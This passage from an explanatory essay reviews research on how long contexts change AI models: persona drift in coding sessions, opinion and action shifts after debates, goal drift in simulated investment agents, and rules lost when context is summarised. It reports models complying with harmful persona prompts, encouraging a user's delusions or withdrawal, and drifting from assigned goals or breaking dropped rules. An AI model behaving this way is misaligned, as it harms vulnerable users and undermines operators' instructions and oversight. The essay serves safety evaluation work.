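Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. Take $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $h=(2,1)$ and $\tau=3$. The position is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, which is 1 below $\tau$, so the formula adds $v$ and gives $(2.6,\,1.8)$, whose position is 3. If the position were 4, the formula would leave $h$ unchanged.

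The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent according to the paper, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall noticeably. In longer simulated conversations, an uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, and an uncapped Llama encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from the world. With capping, Qwen hedged its replies and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama gently suggested contact with other people.

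A 60 percent cut still leaves many harmful replies. The uncapped models complied with between 65 and 89 percent of these prompts, so even the lowest rate would fall only to 26 percent. The side effects may also be somewhat larger than reported, because the researchers chose the best layers and threshold using the same kinds of test that they report. They set the threshold at about the level of an average Assistant reply, so the method presumably adjusts many ordinary replies as well as strange ones.

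None of the three was a frontier model, and none wrote out reasoning before answering. Capping also requires access to a model's internal state, so the developer of a closed model can use it but ordinary customers can't.

### Current models after a day of coding

More recently, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long recorded sessions of people doing real work with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy, so the original session was unaffected. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

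Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. For example, a model might say it has no preferences after filler, but choose Python after a coding session. The drift score is the average score after filler minus the average score after real work. In tests from September 2026, the drift score was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so current models differ widely, even when they come from the same company.

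If the latest message matters most, this result can be reconciled with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models near the Assistant. They measured the internal state while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question.

In the main test, with Claude Sonnet 5, the change was already present a tenth of the way through the session and then shrank slightly. The score changed by an average of only 0.03 across the 169 times that software compacted the context. A shuffled version of the session, or someone else's session, had about the same effect as the real one. So the model seems to have been responding to technical work in general, and hardly at all to the particular history.

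The size of the effect depends heavily on which judge scores it. For Claude Sonnet 5, five AI judges gave average drift scores between −0.12 and 0.17, so even the direction of the drift varied by judge. All five scored some models as drifting more than others. The study also measures manner, such as whether a model admits to liking Python, rather than values. I think the Opus 5 result is good evidence that a long context can change how a current model presents itself, but very little evidence about whether the model would do harm.

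### Changed answers and changed actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models' opinions instead of their manner. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked again. In some trials, the model debated another model for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

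They also measured actions by giving the model a task in which each available tool implied a position. The table shows the percentages of answers and of actions that changed.

| Model | Answers, after debate | Actions, after debate | Answers, after reading | Actions, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
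| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Of the models Geng and colleagues tested on reading, Grok 4 changed the most answers, at 27.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the most actions, at 25.6 percent. When models searched for material themselves, their answers usually changed less. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers, which could easily be ordinary variation from asking a question twice.

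The large figures for debate come from risky requests that Geng and colleagues deliberately chose because one model would answer them and another would refuse. A model is presumably easiest to sway on such borderline cases, so the figures don't mean that GPT-5 would abandon half of its principles. A change of position also isn't always a fault, since a good argument should have some effect. Lampinen and colleagues' work on scripted debates suggests that a model may just be continuing to speak for a side.

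The results for actions are more worrying. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated opinions, so a tester who only asked for its opinion would have missed part of the change. When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but its actions kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten.

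### Keeping a goal for hours

An agent could keep its manner and opinions and still lose sight of what it was asked to do. Researchers call this *goal drift*. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested it in a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. Drift at step $t$ is

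$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't. If the fund has 30 dollars in the first kind and 70 in the second, drift is 0.7. With everything invested, the formula just gives the share in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with the run's history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned in writing resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the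 assigned goal.

Some of this may be inertia. In a related experiment, where the goal changed partway through, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A model that inherits 100 dollars in the wrong stocks and correctly invests 10 new dollars at each of ten steps still ends with a drift score of 0.5. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because they had told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they left out that explanation, GPT-5-mini did noticeably worse, so vague instructions caused some of what looked like a changed aim.

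The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered. The instructions there were to put insured patients first, and treating the sickest first counted as "drift". A model that departs from such an instruction may be applying its values rather than losing track of its goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents drift more readily in some directions than others, and identifies the model's values, outside pressure and accumulated context as factors.

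The most recent measurements are reassuring about ordinary work. The benchmark *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) had agents build browser games from scratch. A build typically took hours and about a thousand model calls, and the software compacted the context several times. The researchers divided each run into quarters and had a language model judge whether sampled actions still served the task.

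GPT-6 Astra's actions served it 100 percent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 99.7 percent and Kimi K3's 96.1 percent. On the largest games, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5 percent, and reached 96.2 percent in the last quarter. Most of its violations were about procedure, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end, mostly because its instructions had changed.

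However, nothing in these tasks gave the agents a reason to pursue a different goal, and a judge that assesses each action separately might miss a subtle shift. Menon and colleagues supplied both such a reason and a bad history, but the models they tested are now old. Repeating their takeover experiment with current models would be useful.

Long runs can also fail suddenly. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the 2025 test Vending-Bench had agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the context filling up, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

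### What a saved note might carry

All of these changes would normally disappear when the context ends, but they could persist if an agent whose character has changed writes a file of notes for its next session. That session starts from the tested weights, but the model may continue in the voice of the notes. If many copies read the file, they could all change in the same way.

Researchers have observed some parts of this process. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, one model's drift passed to another through text alone, though the text was a full record of actions and results rather than notes. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that models also pick up one another's style in 20-turn debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which began to comment on the conversation itself as it does, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily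 influenced. Agents also inherit mistaken conclusions from their own notes, as the agent forecasting bed sales did.

Ding and colleagues' finding that a changed manner survives compaction is only weak evidence that summaries carry the manner over. An unrelated coding session produced the same change, so the technical material left after compaction may have recreated it.

A summary can also change an agent's behaviour by leaving something out. Suppose a shop tells its agent to ask a manager before refunding more than 100 dollars, and no large refund comes up for hours. A summary of the work so far could easily omit the rule, and the agent could then break it without any change in its character. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this kind of summarising, called compaction, tends to erase local rules like this one but preserves the firm prohibitions that safety benchmarks usually test.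 The proposed remedy is to keep local rules separate from the text that software summarises, which works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly.

The more alarming possibility is that a change grows from one session to the next. Suppose that each session passes on a fraction $k$ of the change it inherited and adds a new change of size $u$, so that

$$x_{n+1}=k\,x_n+u$$

If the change starts at zero, with $u=1$ and $k=0.5$, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and levels off at 2. With $k=1.2$, it reaches 26 after ten sessions and keeps growing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which repeated summaries turn a mild preference into a strong one and biases in an agent's memory pull the agent away from its instructions. The paper recommends regularly checking the memory against an unaltered record of what happened.

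This growth is conjecture for character, because nobody appears to have measured $k$. One could measure it by letting an agent's character change in one session, having it write notes, and giving them to a fresh copy. A second copy would get notes with the same facts written by an unchanged agent, and a third would get a neutral paraphrase of the changed agent's notes. If only the changed agent's original notes altered the character of the copy that read them, their style would be responsible. Something in their content would be the cause if the paraphrase had the same effect.

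### Testing the model people will use

A test of dangerous abilities should include documents that a user could supply, because even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about an abstract in their context. A low score without documents may greatly understate what a model can do with a search tool. Tests of dispositions should likewise include harmful examples in the context, since these can gain influence as their number grows.

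Test length matters even if the model never changes. Suppose an agent has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong at every step. A 15-step test would catch the problem about 1.5 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step run would have a 63 percent chance of going wrong. Testers could make up for this by running 200 short tests, which would find about three failures. But short tests would miss a risk that appeared only later in a run, as it might when an agent's actions keep changing over a long debate.

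Long tests are expensive, but testers can get many measurements from one run by copying its context at several points, as Ding and colleagues did. Some changes also appear early. Testers could therefore learn a lot by starting from a realistic context of moderate length instead of an empty one, and by including contexts inherited from a weaker agent.

Companies do test more than single questions. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. Results on one kind of test therefore don't necessarily carry over to the other. The card also says that safety instructions placed at the start of the context on Anthropic's own website improved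 the model's behaviour. So context can also make a model safer, and a customer who uses the same weights without those instructions gets a somewhat different system.

"Several turns" can mean a short chat or the 1,242 turns in one of Ding and colleagues' sessions, so a result means little without the number of turns. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists long context among the capabilities it evaluates, but tests of that ability can't replace tests of behavior over long contexts, because a model can be excellent at finding facts in a long document and still change its manner after reading it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) observed that researchers had tested most alignment methods only on fairly short tasks.

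Even in long tests, evaluators have to decide what counts as failure. An agent that changes its plan because the facts have changed is working correctly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no general criterion for separating sensible adaptation from goal drift. A practical rule, used in the game study, is to compare the agent's actions with its current authorised instructions instead of its original plan. The tester must then keep a reliable record of every authorised change, separate from the agent's own notes.

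### What fixed weights make easier

Fixed weights have advantages for safety. If an agent starts behaving strangely, its operator can clear the context and return it to the state that the developer tested. If the model had learned the behaviour in its weights, the operator would have to restore an older copy, which would also discard whatever else the model had learned since.

A smaller correction may be enough. Ding and colleagues restored the model's usual manner by inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens that included an example of a terse reply. Repeating the instructions before and after the context worked just as well. But reminders on unrelated subjects also helped somewhat, so part of the effect came from interrupting the session with any brief, orderly exchange.

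Fixed weights also make problems easier to investigate. An engineer can save the context in which something went wrong, run the same weights on it many times, and remove passages one at a time to see which mattered. This is much harder when the weights change with every conversation, because each user's copy becomes a slightly different model that would need its own tests.

Notes are easier to inspect and correct than weights, but reading them may not reveal the problem. Each fact about Hitler's life was harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checked the list line by line for dangerous content would have passed it. The amount of text can also make review difficult. Claude's work on the zeta function ran to 31 million tokens. Another model could read the text, but the text might influence that model too.

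Clearing the context also has a drawback, because it removes useful experience along with any change of character. The longer an agent has worked on something, the more its operator loses by starting again, and the more tempting it is to keep a questionable context. Clearing the context also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, in Menon and colleagues' simulated fund, a fresh copy with the right goal would still have to sell the wrong stocks.
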